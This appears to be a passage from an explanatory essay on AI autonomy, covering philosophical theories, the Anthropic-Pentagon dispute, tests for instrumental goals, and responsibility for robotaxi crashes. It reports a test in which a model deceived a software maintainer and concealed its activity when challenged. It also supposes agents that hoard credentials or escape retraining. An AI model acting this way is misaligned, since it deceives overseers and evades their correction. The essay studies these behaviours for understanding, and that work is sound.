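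The two sides also worried about independence from different parties. Anthropic feared weapons too independent of the people using them, while the Pentagon feared a model too dependent on its developer's rules. One system could have both faults. It might attack the wrong vehicle because no officer had to approve the target, and later refuse a lawful order because of its training.

In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. In August Rita Lin, a judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic.

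On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that somebody will "manipulate" how a technology works. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude in this sense when it trains it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's "noble intentions" make no difference. He took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the majority had stretched the meaning of "manipulate".

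The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The Associated Press notes that the ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic said it was considering further review, which could include asking the full appeals court to hear the case. The judges could decide whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk without deciding what a fully autonomous weapon is, so the officer watching the ship's gun would still not know whether Anthropic's limit applied to her.

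## Asking whose goals and standards the machine acts on

When Claude refused some government requests, as PJ Media reported, it acted independently of the officials who made them. But Anthropic had trained it to refuse certain tasks, so it may have been applying Anthropic's standards and not its own. The same doubt applies to machines that never refuse anything. The software company's coding agent can work all night without help and still pursue only goals that somebody gave it.

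### Executive and motivational autonomy

In his 1995 paper, Castelfranchi distinguished two kinds of independence from other agents. Executive autonomy is the freedom to choose how to reach a goal that someone else has set. Motivational autonomy means having goals of one's own and adopting other people's goals only for one's own reasons. A courier who picks her own route to an address has executive autonomy. She also has motivational autonomy, because she took the job to pay her rent and can leave it. A delivery robot that picks its own route has only executive autonomy.

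Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes "weak" from "strong" autonomy in nearly the same way, and adds that a strongly autonomous system can revise its goals and values when necessary.

An agent can have motivational autonomy without being selfish. Castelfranchi points out that people constantly adopt each other's goals, occasionally out of altruism, more often for some personal benefit, and sometimes because they share an aim. Even an order can become a person's own goal if they could disobey and have some motive for obeying. He contrasts this with a goal that somebody else writes into the agent, which leaves it no real choice.

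Obedience is a poor test of motivational autonomy. A soldier who follows orders because he believes in the war has this autonomy, while a robot whose programmer has written "wander wherever you like" into its memory lacks it, even though the robot looks much freer.

### Goals that come from motivations

The best-known attempt to turn this idea into an engineering definition is Luck and d'Inverno's *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (1995), which sorts everything into three nested classes. An object is anything with features and possible actions, such as a coffee cup. An agent is an object that serves a goal, so the cup is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee, even though the goal is the drinker's. An autonomous agent is an agent with motivations, which are desires or preferences that can give rise to goals.

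The argument for motivations is that some agents must generate their own goals. A cup gets its goal from the person drinking from it, but if every agent got its goals from another, there would be no goals to pass on. Unlike a goal, a motivation does not describe a particular state of affairs to bring about. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may lead someone to adopt the goal of robbing a bank.

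Luck and d'Inverno apply this to a robot on a car production line. They give it three motivations: achievement (fitting tyres), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). Normally it generates goals to fit tyres. Without being told to, it replaces them with a goal of recharging when its power runs low, and generates a goal of pausing when it is about to overheat.

This shows flexibility, but "achievement" here means doing what the manufacturer wants. Luck and d'Inverno call motivations "non-derivative", and the robot indeed doesn't infer from anything more basic that it should fit tyres. But its motivation came from engineers who wanted cars, so the chain of borrowed goals continues past the robot to them. Their formal definition also requires only that an agent have at least one motivation, so a designer could make many ordinary machines count as autonomous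 by relabelling a rule as a motivation.

Judging whether a motivation is the machine's own therefore requires an account of ownership. Philosophers have offered several, which we can compare using two machines. The first is a parcel-sorting robot trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and learns which choices bring the most reward over time. The robot's engineers reward it with 1 point for each parcel it puts in the right bin and take away 5 for each one it drops. The second is the coding agent. Its language model first learned from text written by people, and its developer then trained it to be helpful and to refuse some requests.

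### Kant: giving oneself a law

For Kant, a person is autonomous when she acts on a principle that her own reason could accept as a law for everyone, rather than only on her desires or another person's authority. In one of his examples, a shopkeeper charges honest prices, as duty requires, but does so because cheating would be bad for business. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, explains Kant's related distinction between legality, which concerns how people's outward choices fit together, and morality, which concerns their inner motivation. A machine's record of good behaviour is evidence only about its outward choices.

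Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, adapt the Kantian account to machines. Their argument has four steps:

1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply necessary conditions for that coherence.
4. So an autonomous action can't be unethical.

They accept that circuits cause everything a machine does. In their sense, an action can be explained both by physical causes and by reasons. A mosquito's bite is not an action because it has only a biological explanation. When a person holds her breath to stop her hiccups, her neurons explain what she does, but so does her belief that it might work.

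The third step depends on the idea that if a reason justifies my action, it justifies the same action for anyone in the same position. Someone who lies whenever it is convenient must be able to suppose that everyone does so. If everyone did, nobody would believe convenient lies and telling them would achieve nothing, so the reason is self-defeating.

A designer might try to get around the test with very narrow rules. Hooker and Kim imagine a self-driving ambulance with a separate instruction to use its siren for non-emergency trips between each pair of addresses at each hour. Each instruction would apply so rarely that other drivers would never notice. They reply that the test applies to the real, general reason for using the siren, which is that it saves time. If every ambulance used its siren to save time, drivers would stop making way.

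The parcel robot doesn't have reasons that anyone could test like this. It puts a parcel in bin 4 because its network assigns that action a higher value. Hooker and Kim suggest writing such behaviour as an if-then plan, in which the robot takes an action if a network with a certain design and training recommends it. An ethicist can assess this plan, but the reason for trusting the network is the designer's. Hooker and Kim say that, for machines that are not yet autonomous, the principles apply to the human designer.

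The coding agent is a harder case because it can state reasons. It might refuse to alter a failing test and give the Kantian argument that tests would be worthless if every programmer altered the ones they failed. To check whether this argument explains the refusal, a tester could give the agent a scratch copy of the program whose tests nobody will rely on. If the agent still refuses and gives the same argument, it is probably repeating something it learned. If, across many such cases, it refuses when the argument applies and not when it doesn't, it is more plausible that the argument explains the refusals.

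Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) hold in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* that Kantian self-government also requires some form of consciousness, which no test of this kind could establish. Hooker and Kim require only that it be reasonable to attribute the reasons to the agent.

Hooker and Kim's conclusion has a problem that Henry Sidgwick pointed out in Kant's own theory in the nineteenth century. If people act autonomously only when they act ethically, a burglar doesn't burgle autonomously, and it becomes hard to say why he is to blame. By the same reasoning, a machine that skilfully cheats people out of their money without any human help isn't "truly autonomous". The paper's title is therefore reassuring only about machines that meet its definition of autonomy, and Hooker and Kim don't claim that a machine free of human control would meet it.

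### Frankfurt: endorsing one's own desires

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an account of free will that doesn't require the agent to be good, and many philosophers have since used it to explain autonomy. People want things, such as a cigarette, and they also have desires about their desires, such as a wish not to want one. An addict who hates his craving but gives in to it is moved by a desire he rejects, while a willing addict is glad of his craving. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that doesn't care which of its desires moves it.

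The parcel robot is a wanton at best, since nothing in it assesses whether the penalty for dropping a parcel ought to be 5 points. Its engineers could add a program that adjusts the penalty. Yamada treats the ability to rebuild one's own standards of evaluation as the mark of strong autonomy. But if the program adjusts the penalty only to increase the warehouse's profits, the robot has gained a higher target that nothing in it assesses either. Gary Watson raised this problem for Frankfurt in 1975. A desire isn't truly a person's own just because it is about another desire, since she might not care about the second desire either. Frankfurt later answered that a person can settle the matter by identifying with a desire wholeheartedly, but it is hard to say what that would mean for a machine.

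If the coding agent writes that it is glad to be careful, that is weak evidence that the standard is its own, because the same model would probably say it was just as glad to be reckless if a user asked it to play a reckless programmer. An assessment that changes what the agent does later would be better evidence. *From Text to Life* (2024) describes "self-rewarding" language-model agents that assess their own experiences and then train themselves on the best examples. If such an agent rated its hasty repairs poorly, later versions would make fewer of them. This resembles the structure Frankfurt described, in which an agent's standards govern its own dispositions.

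It is still unclear who is doing the endorsing. Michael Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, says that a fully autonomous agent must arrive at a life-plan of its own, and that explaining what makes the plan its own presumably requires an account of the self. A single language model may serve thousands of customers at once and keep nothing from their sessions. Barandiaran and Almendros, in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024), compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Developers can give an agent similar notes in memory files, so this obstacle may be temporary.

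### The enactive account: standards that come from staying alive

Enactive philosophers and biologists start from a simpler kind of creature. On their account, standards exist in the first place because a living thing must keep itself going, and some events help it to do so while others don't. Barandiaran and Almendros apply three conditions for being an agent:

- **Individuality:** the system produces or sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
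- **Normativity:** things are good or bad for it according to what it needs in order to continue.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system itself is the source of the changes it makes in its dealings with the environment.

A bacterium meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water. Sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, and it swims towards the sugar. When a nurse turns a hospital patient in bed, the patient benefits by his own standards, but the turning isn't his action, because the nurse is its source.

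The parcel robot meets some of these requirements better than others. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether its criteria for success come from itself. A reinforcement-learning agent can evaluate its own behaviour by judging actions on what they lead to over time, but its criteria come from outside, in the reward function. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, so he has no obvious motive to understate what it can do.

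Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fall "decisively short". People have to keep the models running, training adjusts them towards targets that have nothing to do with their own survival, and they respond to prompts. Tools can let a model cause more of what happens, but they don't give it standards of its own. Some of the evidence is out of date. Barandiaran and Almendros write that a model never realises its mistake unless somebody prompts it, but coding agents now run tests and fix their failed code without a further request. Their point about standards still holds, because nothing bad happens to the agent if the bug stays in the program.

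One objection to the account is that people don't always act to stay alive. A hunger striker acts on her own standards even though doing so may kill her. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that a person is also a network of habits and projects that sustains itself through her actions, so she can act to preserve who she is as well as her body. This reply makes the account more plausible, but it also makes it easier for machines to qualify. If habits can be enough, a machine whose learned habits sustained each other might qualify without being alive.

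Not everyone accepts that self-maintenance is the right kind of autonomy. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would call a single-celled organism self-regulating but not authentic, because its response to light depends on what kind of organism it is rather than on what it has learned as an individual. A bacterium may therefore be the standard example of an agent on one account but not count as one on another.

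### Machines that regulate themselves or choose what to learn

Engineers have tried to supply what the parcel robot lacks. In intrinsic motivation, a machine computes some of its own rewards, often from how much it is learning. A robot's reward might be the drop in its prediction error. If its error falls from 10 to 6 as it explores a new drum, its reward is 4. It gets no reward from a drum it already understands, or from a screen of random static, where its error stays at 10 however long it watches. It therefore looks for things it can learn about, without anyone listing them in advance.

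Another approach gives the machine needs. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes that artificial agents monitor internal variables such as energy, heat and strain, and pay a cost when these leave a preferred range. In a simplified form, the agent's reward is:

reward = task reward − λ × internal cost

The number λ sets how much the machine's own condition matters compared with its task. Suppose the parcel robot's charge should stay above 20%, and each percentage point below that brings a penalty of 1, multiplied by λ. Sorting one more parcel would bring a reward of 10 but leave the charge at 15%. If λ is 1, the net reward for sorting is 10 − 5 = 5. If λ is 3, it is 10 − 15 = −5, and the robot does better to recharge for a reward of zero.

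Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent success at the task from making up for severe internal damage. Subtraction alone doesn't guarantee that. With λ at 3, a parcel worth 100 points would still be worth 85, so the robot would sort it and run its battery down. The engineer would have to add an absolute limit, or a penalty that can grow larger than any reward.

The robot now responds to its own condition, which is more than a label. But an engineer chose the safe range and the value of λ, and Candia-Rivera concedes that such machines' objectives are "externally imposed by design". An enactivist would add that nothing is really at stake for the robot. A robot with a flat battery can sit in a cupboard for a year and then start again, while a bacterium that runs out of energy for long enough falls apart. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance in a machine would mean keeping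 its battery charged, its hardware intact or its skills in practice.

The best reply is that some robots set their own learning goals. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of autonomous operation. At the lowest, a system finds the best way to do an assigned task. At the next, it also invents subgoals and learns skills it can combine to do the task. At the highest, it has no specific task and learns throughout its life, using signals such as surprise or improvement to discover new goals. A robot at this level, left in a playroom, might choose to practise stacking blocks even though its designers never thought of blocks, because they fixed only the form of its goals and not their content.

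Two such robots with identical software could have quite different goals after a month in different rooms. The philosopher Margaret Boden, whose analysis Wheeler discusses, counts this individuality towards a system's autonomy, along with mechanisms that the system generated itself and the ability to reflect on and modify them. By these criteria, the playroom robot is much more autonomous than the tyre-fitting one. But Van Lier and colleagues say that its designers have given it the "meta-task" of learning as much as possible, and that only "human or full autonomy" includes setting final goals.

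### The argument from installed goals

All these machines face the same objection. Their designers chose the reward, the safe range for the battery or the instruction to keep learning, so whatever the machine does serves ends that came from someone else. In full, the argument goes:

1. Designers chose the machine's ultimate ends.
2. An end that somebody else chose for an agent isn't the agent's own.
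3. So the machine's ultimate ends aren't its own.

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports that sceptics say humans arrange for any new goals a machine acquires, and that the machine doesn't care either way. These are separate objections, because the first is about where the goals came from and the second is about what the machine is like now. Evidence about its designers therefore can't settle whether it cares.

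The first premise is accurate for the parcel robot but less so for the coding agent. Its developer didn't choose most of what the model picked up from text by millions of people, and may have spent months trying to remove some of it. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) argues that language models show some autonomy because their outputs reflect goals or values from their training data. That goes too far in the other direction. A goal that the developer didn't plan isn't necessarily the model's own, just as a person doesn't choose her accent merely because her parents didn't plan it.

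The second premise is the weaker one, because it implies that most of people's goals are not their own either. *Creating Complex Goals*, a forum post on how such goals develop, notes that nobody is born wanting a PhD or followers on Instagram. Suppose a mother starts her son on the violin at four and praises him for practising until he wants to be a violinist. The premise implies that his ambition is still not his own at forty, after twenty years in an orchestra, which hardly anyone believes.

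Philosophers who debate manipulation are trying to say what separates upbringing from interference. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher whose values developed over her life. Beth is just as talented but less single-minded, until brainwashers hired by the dean secretly give her a copy of Ann's values. Beth now endorses her long hours as fully as Ann does. Frankfurt, who thought the history of a desire was irrelevant, would have to treat the two women alike. Mele thinks that only Ann's devotion to work is autonomous, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life and left her with values she can't in practice shed.

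John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza also think that history matters. In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, they argue that a person is morally responsible for an action only if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is her own. She makes the process her own by coming to see herself, on good evidence, as someone whose choices affect the world and whom others may fairly praise or blame. Children learn to see themselves this way gradually, partly because adults treat them as responsible a little before they are. The violinist went through this, but Beth had no chance to make what the brainwashers put in place her own.

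A machine's initial training is more like a later case of Mele's than like Beth's brainwashing, because the machine had no earlier values or powers of judgement to bypass. In the later case, a goddess assembles a human zygote in a world where the laws of nature determine everything. She designs it to grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a particular act thirty years later. Ernie reflects and reasons as well as anyone. Some people think he isn't free because she planned his act. Others think he is as free as an identical man whose zygote came about by chance. Mele doesn't take a side. Anyone who thinks Ernie is free should also accept that design alone doesn't stop a machine's goals from being its own.

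Retraining is different because the model may already be able to assess its goals. If its developer changed them without engaging that ability, the change would resemble what happened to Beth.

So the fact that somebody installed the goals doesn't distinguish machines from people, and the precision with which they were installed doesn't clearly do so either. A developer can test a model thousands of times and adjust it, which no parent can do with a child, but people disagree about Ernie even though the goddess's precision was perfect.

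The distinction is better based on what happens afterwards. At fifteen, the violinist can decide that he hates the violin. His mother can argue with him or stop paying for lessons, but she can't make him want it again. He also has grounds for objecting that didn't come from her, such as tiredness, friendships and other interests. A language model usually can't reject a lesson during training, and if it later departs from its goals, the developer can retrain it until it follows them again. This lends some support to Ferreira's view that what matters is authority over a system, not the origin of its goals.

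These differences are large at present, but they aren't inherent to machines. A system might one day be able to examine its trained goals and drop the ones it couldn't justify, after its developer had lost the power to retrain it. Its position would then be much closer to the violinist's. It would have a better claim to motivational autonomy, and people would have less oversight of it.

### Relational autonomy

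The violinist could not have had goals of his own without other people. Feminist philosophers have made this point central to the theory of autonomy, and Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected several versions of it in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). They keep the concept of autonomy because it helps explain what oppression takes away from people. But they reject the ideal of a man who rules himself because he needs nobody, which tends to overlook the people who raised him and cook his meals.

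In causal versions of the relational theory, relationships develop the skills that self-rule requires. A child learns to weigh reasons by arguing with adults who take her seriously, and if none do, she may stop trusting her own judgement. In constitutive versions, a person's social position is part of what autonomy is, so a woman whose husband can legally overrule her decisions lacks autonomy, however clearly she thinks. Castelfranchi uses "relational" in a different sense, to mean only that an agent is autonomous from some particular party.

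Relational theorists also ask which relationships damage self-rule. Thomas Hill described a wife who always happily defers to her husband. If she endorses her deference, she seems to be autonomous on Frankfurt's account. Stoljar argues that preferences which rest on oppressive ideas about women are not autonomous, even if the woman has thought them over. Others reply that this view disrespects women who have reflected and still choose a traditional life, and that autonomy should be judged by how a woman reflects, whatever she concludes.

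Part of this carries over to machines. Dependence on others doesn't rule out self-rule, so a coding agent could have goals of its own even though it learned language from people and asks its user questions. But in the human case, relationships support a capacity for self-rule, and dependence without that capacity isn't autonomy. Someone who claims relational autonomy for a language model has to show that its exchanges with people improve its ability to assess and choose goals. If the model agreed with whichever user spoke last, that would be evidence against the claim.

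The case of the deferential wife is also relevant, because a developer may train a model to be helpful and describe itself as content with that. If Stoljar is right about the wife, the model's contentment doesn't show that its helpfulness is autonomous. But the complaint on the wife's behalf is that her upbringing stunted abilities and interests she would otherwise have had. The model had no earlier life for its training to stunt, and whether it has interests at all is a question about its moral standing.

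At present, the theory may be more useful for studying how machines affect people. IAS-Research's *Outonomy* project, which aims to extend the biological account of autonomy to relationships and surroundings, treats increasingly autonomous AI as part of the human environment, where it can threaten or strengthen people's ability to govern themselves.

### Telling a subgoal from a goal of the system's own

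A coding agent that has to fix a bug may set itself goals that nobody gave it, such as freeing disk space, installing a tool or obtaining a password, because they help it make the repair. Fourie calls these instrumental goals, meaning unprogrammed goals that help a system reach the ones its programmers gave it.

An instrumental goal can be harmful, deceptive and contrary to what anyone wanted, and still be only a means to the assigned task. Fourie recounts a report by the UK AI Security Institute on a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model created several fake identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a piece of software to approve malicious code. When somebody challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie describes the model as pursuing its programmed goal, though it could easily seem to be acting as if it had a will of its own.

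Finding the same goal in many different tasks doesn't settle whose goal it is either. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) explains the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that superintelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, because these are useful for almost anything. An agent that collects passwords in every task may do so because they help with each one.

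Castelfranchi's account of adopted goals suggests a better test. Someone who adopts another person's goal holds it "since and until" it is that person's goal, and so drops it when that person does. A tester can therefore change the task and see whether the machine keeps the suspicious goal.

| What the tester changes | If it is a subgoal | If it is the system's own |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels the task | The system stops pursuing it | The system continues |
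| Supplies what the subgoal was meant to achieve | The system stops pursuing it | The system continues |
| Makes the subgoal harmful to the task | The system drops it | The system accepts a worse result on the task |
| Sets a task for which it is useless | It doesn't appear | It appears anyway |

Suppose the software company notices that its agent has been saving copies of login keys. It gives the agent 40 repairs that will need a key again later and 40 that clearly won't. If the agent saves the key in 38 of the first group and 3 of the second, it is almost certainly saving keys to complete the repairs. If it saves the key in 38 of the first group and 36 of the second, the repairs don't explain why it saves keys.

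That still doesn't establish that the agent has a goal. It may have copied a habit from programmers whose scripts always saved keys, or the developer may have trained it to prepare for later work. The company could block the folder where the agent puts the copies. An agent acting from habit would probably stop at the error message, whereas one pursuing a goal would look for another place to put them. The company should also repeat the trial after each round of training, because something the agent first did as a means can become a goal in itself. Castelfranchi lists this among the ways people acquire new ultimate goals, as when someone who saved for years to buy a house can't stop saving once she owns it.

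If the agent keeps finding new places to save keys that no task requires, saving them is its own goal in the sense that it doesn't depend on the current task or user. Kant and the enactivists could still deny that the goal is fully the agent's, since training may have put it there. The company can change the keys and find out where the behaviour came from before settling that question.

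## What a finding of autonomy shows about responsibility and moral standing

Suppose the software company's coding agent deletes a customer's records overnight. The manager says nobody is to blame, because nobody told the agent to do it. A newspaper reports that the agent behaved badly. When an engineer goes to shut it down, a colleague asks whether that would be fair to the agent. All three start from the fact that the agent was working independently of its operator, but that fact doesn't by itself justify any of their reactions.

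The manager's conclusion is about people's responsibility. The newspaper treats the agent as a moral agent, a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible. The colleague wonders whether it is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. Most adults are both, while a newborn is only a moral patient.

### Whether anyone is responsible

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) is the best-known version of the manager's argument. It starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. It specifies what the machine will do, so an operator who switches the machine on accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible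 for the fire, but if the candle exploded, the manufacturer is.

A machine that keeps learning while it works can leave nobody responsible for what it does. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the flow of passengers and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that the executive misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Better engineering wouldn't have eliminated such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Nobody had enough control over the lift to be responsible for the delay, and Matthias calls this the responsibility gap.

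Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap applies only to a machine that is independent of its developer as well as its operator, in that its behaviour depends on what it learned after it left the factory. A lift with a fixed program also works unattended, but it doesn't create the gap, because its manufacturer can predict what it will do.

Even then, his standard of control seems too strict. In a footnote he dismisses statistical knowledge because knowing how 97% of lifts perform doesn't rule out errors. But people are often responsible for risks they could only estimate. A driver who knows that her brakes fail once in a thousand stops can't predict which stop it will be, but she is still to blame if they fail and she hits somebody. Matthias accepts part of this in another footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.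 He treats that as a separate matter, though it may matter most to the executive's lawyers.

The gap also doesn't have to leave victims uncompensated. Matthias points out that society already accepts some losses that are nobody's fault and spreads their cost through taxes and insurance. His example is a remotely controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks who should stand trial. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and couldn't control choices it based on later experience. The officer who sent it could be held responsible for an ordinary shell that missed its target, but this weapon chose its own target. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could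 suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths, so he concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons. Matthias instead thought society couldn't do without learning machines and would have to adapt its morality and laws to them.

Sparrow means much more by "autonomous" than the American directive does. He says "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. His argument is about machines that act for reasons, with something like desires, beliefs and values of their own. A warship's defence gun can meet the directive's definition without having anything like these, so a government can't use Sparrow's argument to show that nobody is responsible for what the gun does.

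Sparrow compares his imagined machines to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but aren't fully responsible for them. The comparison may count against him. We still blame a commander who sends a ten-year-old into battle, even if the child then acts independently, and international law treats using children under 15 in combat as a war crime. Sparrow could reply that the commander is guilty of sending the child but not of each killing the child commits. That difference is real, but it leaves a much smaller gap in responsibility than "no one is responsible" suggests.

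Sparrow's remaining worry is that blaming the officer would be unfair to her. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. If she could have refused, making her answer for the results is much less unfair. But her promise doesn't make her guilty of a massacre she neither ordered nor foresaw. It means that someone must explain the deaths and accept the consequences, which may be enough for the public but not for a relative who wants to know whose fault it was.

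### The reply that people decide who answers

The philosopher Deborah Johnson, in work with Merel Noorman and with Mario Verdicchio, argues that people decide which tasks to delegate to a machine, what it may do and who will answer for the results, so machines do not take control away from them. On this view, if nobody is answerable for a machine, people have arranged things badly and can arrange them differently.

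In another of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. Matthias suggests that nobody could have foreseen this. On Johnson's side of the argument, the designers gave the dog the goal of saving power and legs that could gallop, so they should also have programmed it to avoid obstacles. And whatever the machine later learns, a person decides to put something that can hurt children into people's homes. Including people in the description of the system reminds an investigator to look for these decisions.

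The reply is more convincing about answerability than about blame. Showing that somebody made a decision doesn't show that they made it badly. Hundreds of engineers may each have contributed a small part of the dog's software, all with reasonable care. A law can still require the manufacturer to explain the injury, pay for it and repair the other dogs, because none of those duties depends on finding a guilty person. So Matthias could be right that nobody deserves blame for a particular accident, even if Johnson and her colleagues are right that somebody should have to answer for it.

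### A robotaxi drags a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The driverless car also hit her. According to Cruise, the car then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

Cruise had remote assistants who could advise its cars. The Autopian quotes an investigation report in which one assistant described seeing a "ped flung onto hood of AV", while another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". It isn't clear that either had time to stop the car. According to Fortune (2024), an exhaustive internal investigation couldn't establish exactly what the remote team saw that evening.

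The car pulled over independently of its remote staff for a few seconds, when their judgement would have been valuable. That is a good reason not to blame them for the dragging, unless it turns out that they could have stopped it, but it doesn't show that nobody was responsible. Pulling over after a collision is the sort of thing engineers plan, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the car learned to do it on the road. Even if a trained network supplied the wrong classification, people had decided to let the car act on it without anyone first checking where the pedestrian was. Matthias's responsibility gap arises only when the developer couldn't predict or control the machine's behaviour, and this looks more like a situation that the developer failed to plan for. Sparrow's argument doesn't apply, because the car wasn't pursuing ends of its own.

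Johnson's approach is to ask who delegated the decision to pull over and who was supposed to answer for it. In both cases, it was Cruise. Before the end of the month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had withdrawn the company's permission to operate, and regulators were alleging that it had withheld important details from them. That allegation is about what Cruise's people did after the crash, so the car's autonomy is irrelevant to it.

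The hit-and-run driver was to blame for the first impact, but other questions about blame remain. Cruise says its own car could not have avoided hitting the woman, but a chart it prepared for questions from the media states that the car "detected the pedestrian at all times", so it is unclear whether the car could have braked sooner. It may also be that no single engineer at Cruise did anything bad enough to deserve much blame.

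Remote helpers can contribute much more to a failure. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident in Austin that Markey's office cited. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent remote assistance a question about whether the bus had active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt. The agent made an obvious mistake, but Waymo had chosen to let the agent's answer decide whether the car would pass the bus.

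In November 2026 the federal road-safety regulator opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). A month earlier, Waymo had told the regulator that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software after incidents with school buses. The regulator is now investigating whether the recall worked, as Chen (2026) explains in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. It has directed these inquiries at the company, not the agent in Michigan. Johnson and her colleagues have this kind of arrangement in mind, and it works without anyone first deciding whether the car or the agent was more at fault.

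At the other extreme, a remote helper may have no part in an accident. When a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica that January, causing minor injuries, the remote agent's reported role began only afterwards, with a call to the emergency services, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Sometimes the helper is the driver. In one of two crashes described in Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, a remote operator took control of a Tesla, sped up and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence. If all these vehicles are called autonomous, an investigator can't tell from the label what part a remote helper played in an accident.

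### Whether the machine is a moral agent

The newspaper's claim that the coding agent behaved badly has some philosophical support. In 2004 Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued that a machine can be a moral agent without a mind, free will or responsibility for what it does. In their view, whether it is one depends on the level of description, meaning the set of features an observer takes into account.

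At a given level, they call something an agent if it meets three conditions:

- **Interactivity:** it and its surroundings can affect each other.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its own state without an immediate prompt from outside.
- **Adaptability:** its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

It is a moral agent if it can also do things that cause moral good or harm.

The hotel's pricing agent tripled its prices during an evacuation. A guest who sees only the prices can tell that they respond to demand, sometimes change at midnight without a new booking, and follow a different pattern after a month of empty rooms. At this level of description, the program meets all three conditions for agency, and it is a moral agent because its prices can harm people. An engineer who reads the code may see one fixed rule that updates the pattern. At her level, the rules never change,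 so the program isn't adaptable and isn't an agent.

Autonomy in this sense is very easy to achieve. A clock has it, since its hands move without anyone touching them. This kind of autonomy doesn't depend on whether the hotel's staff supervise the prices, so a program could have it even if a manager approved every change.

Floridi and Sanders separate moral agency from responsibility with the example of a search-and-rescue dog. The dog does something good when it finds a missing person, but it is playing a game and isn't morally responsible for the rescue. They think people should treat harmful programs similarly, by correcting, disconnecting or deleting them without asking whether they deserve it.

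This is useful because the hotel can identify the program as the source of the harm and switch it off before anyone has settled whether programs have intentions. But "moral agent" is a misleading name for something that can't be responsible, because most people who hear it will assume they can blame the program instead of the hotel. Floridi and Sanders don't draw that conclusion, and their account leaves the hotel's managers as responsible as before. Johnson replied in 2006 that computer systems belong in moral discussion because people build their intentions into them, but that the systems aren't moral agents because they have no intentions to act.

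It is also harder to accept that blame depends on the level of description than that harm does. Learning more about a burglar's brain doesn't change whether he did wrong. If the program stops being a moral agent as soon as the engineer reads its code, then the label "moral agent" partly describes what the guest doesn't know about the program.

Patrik Stensson and Anders Jansson took nearly the opposite position in 2014, arguing that the term "autonomous technology" causes confusion because it implies qualities that technology cannot have. In people, autonomy involves choosing for oneself and answering for the choice. Someone who hears a car called autonomous may therefore look to the car for an explanation that only people can give.

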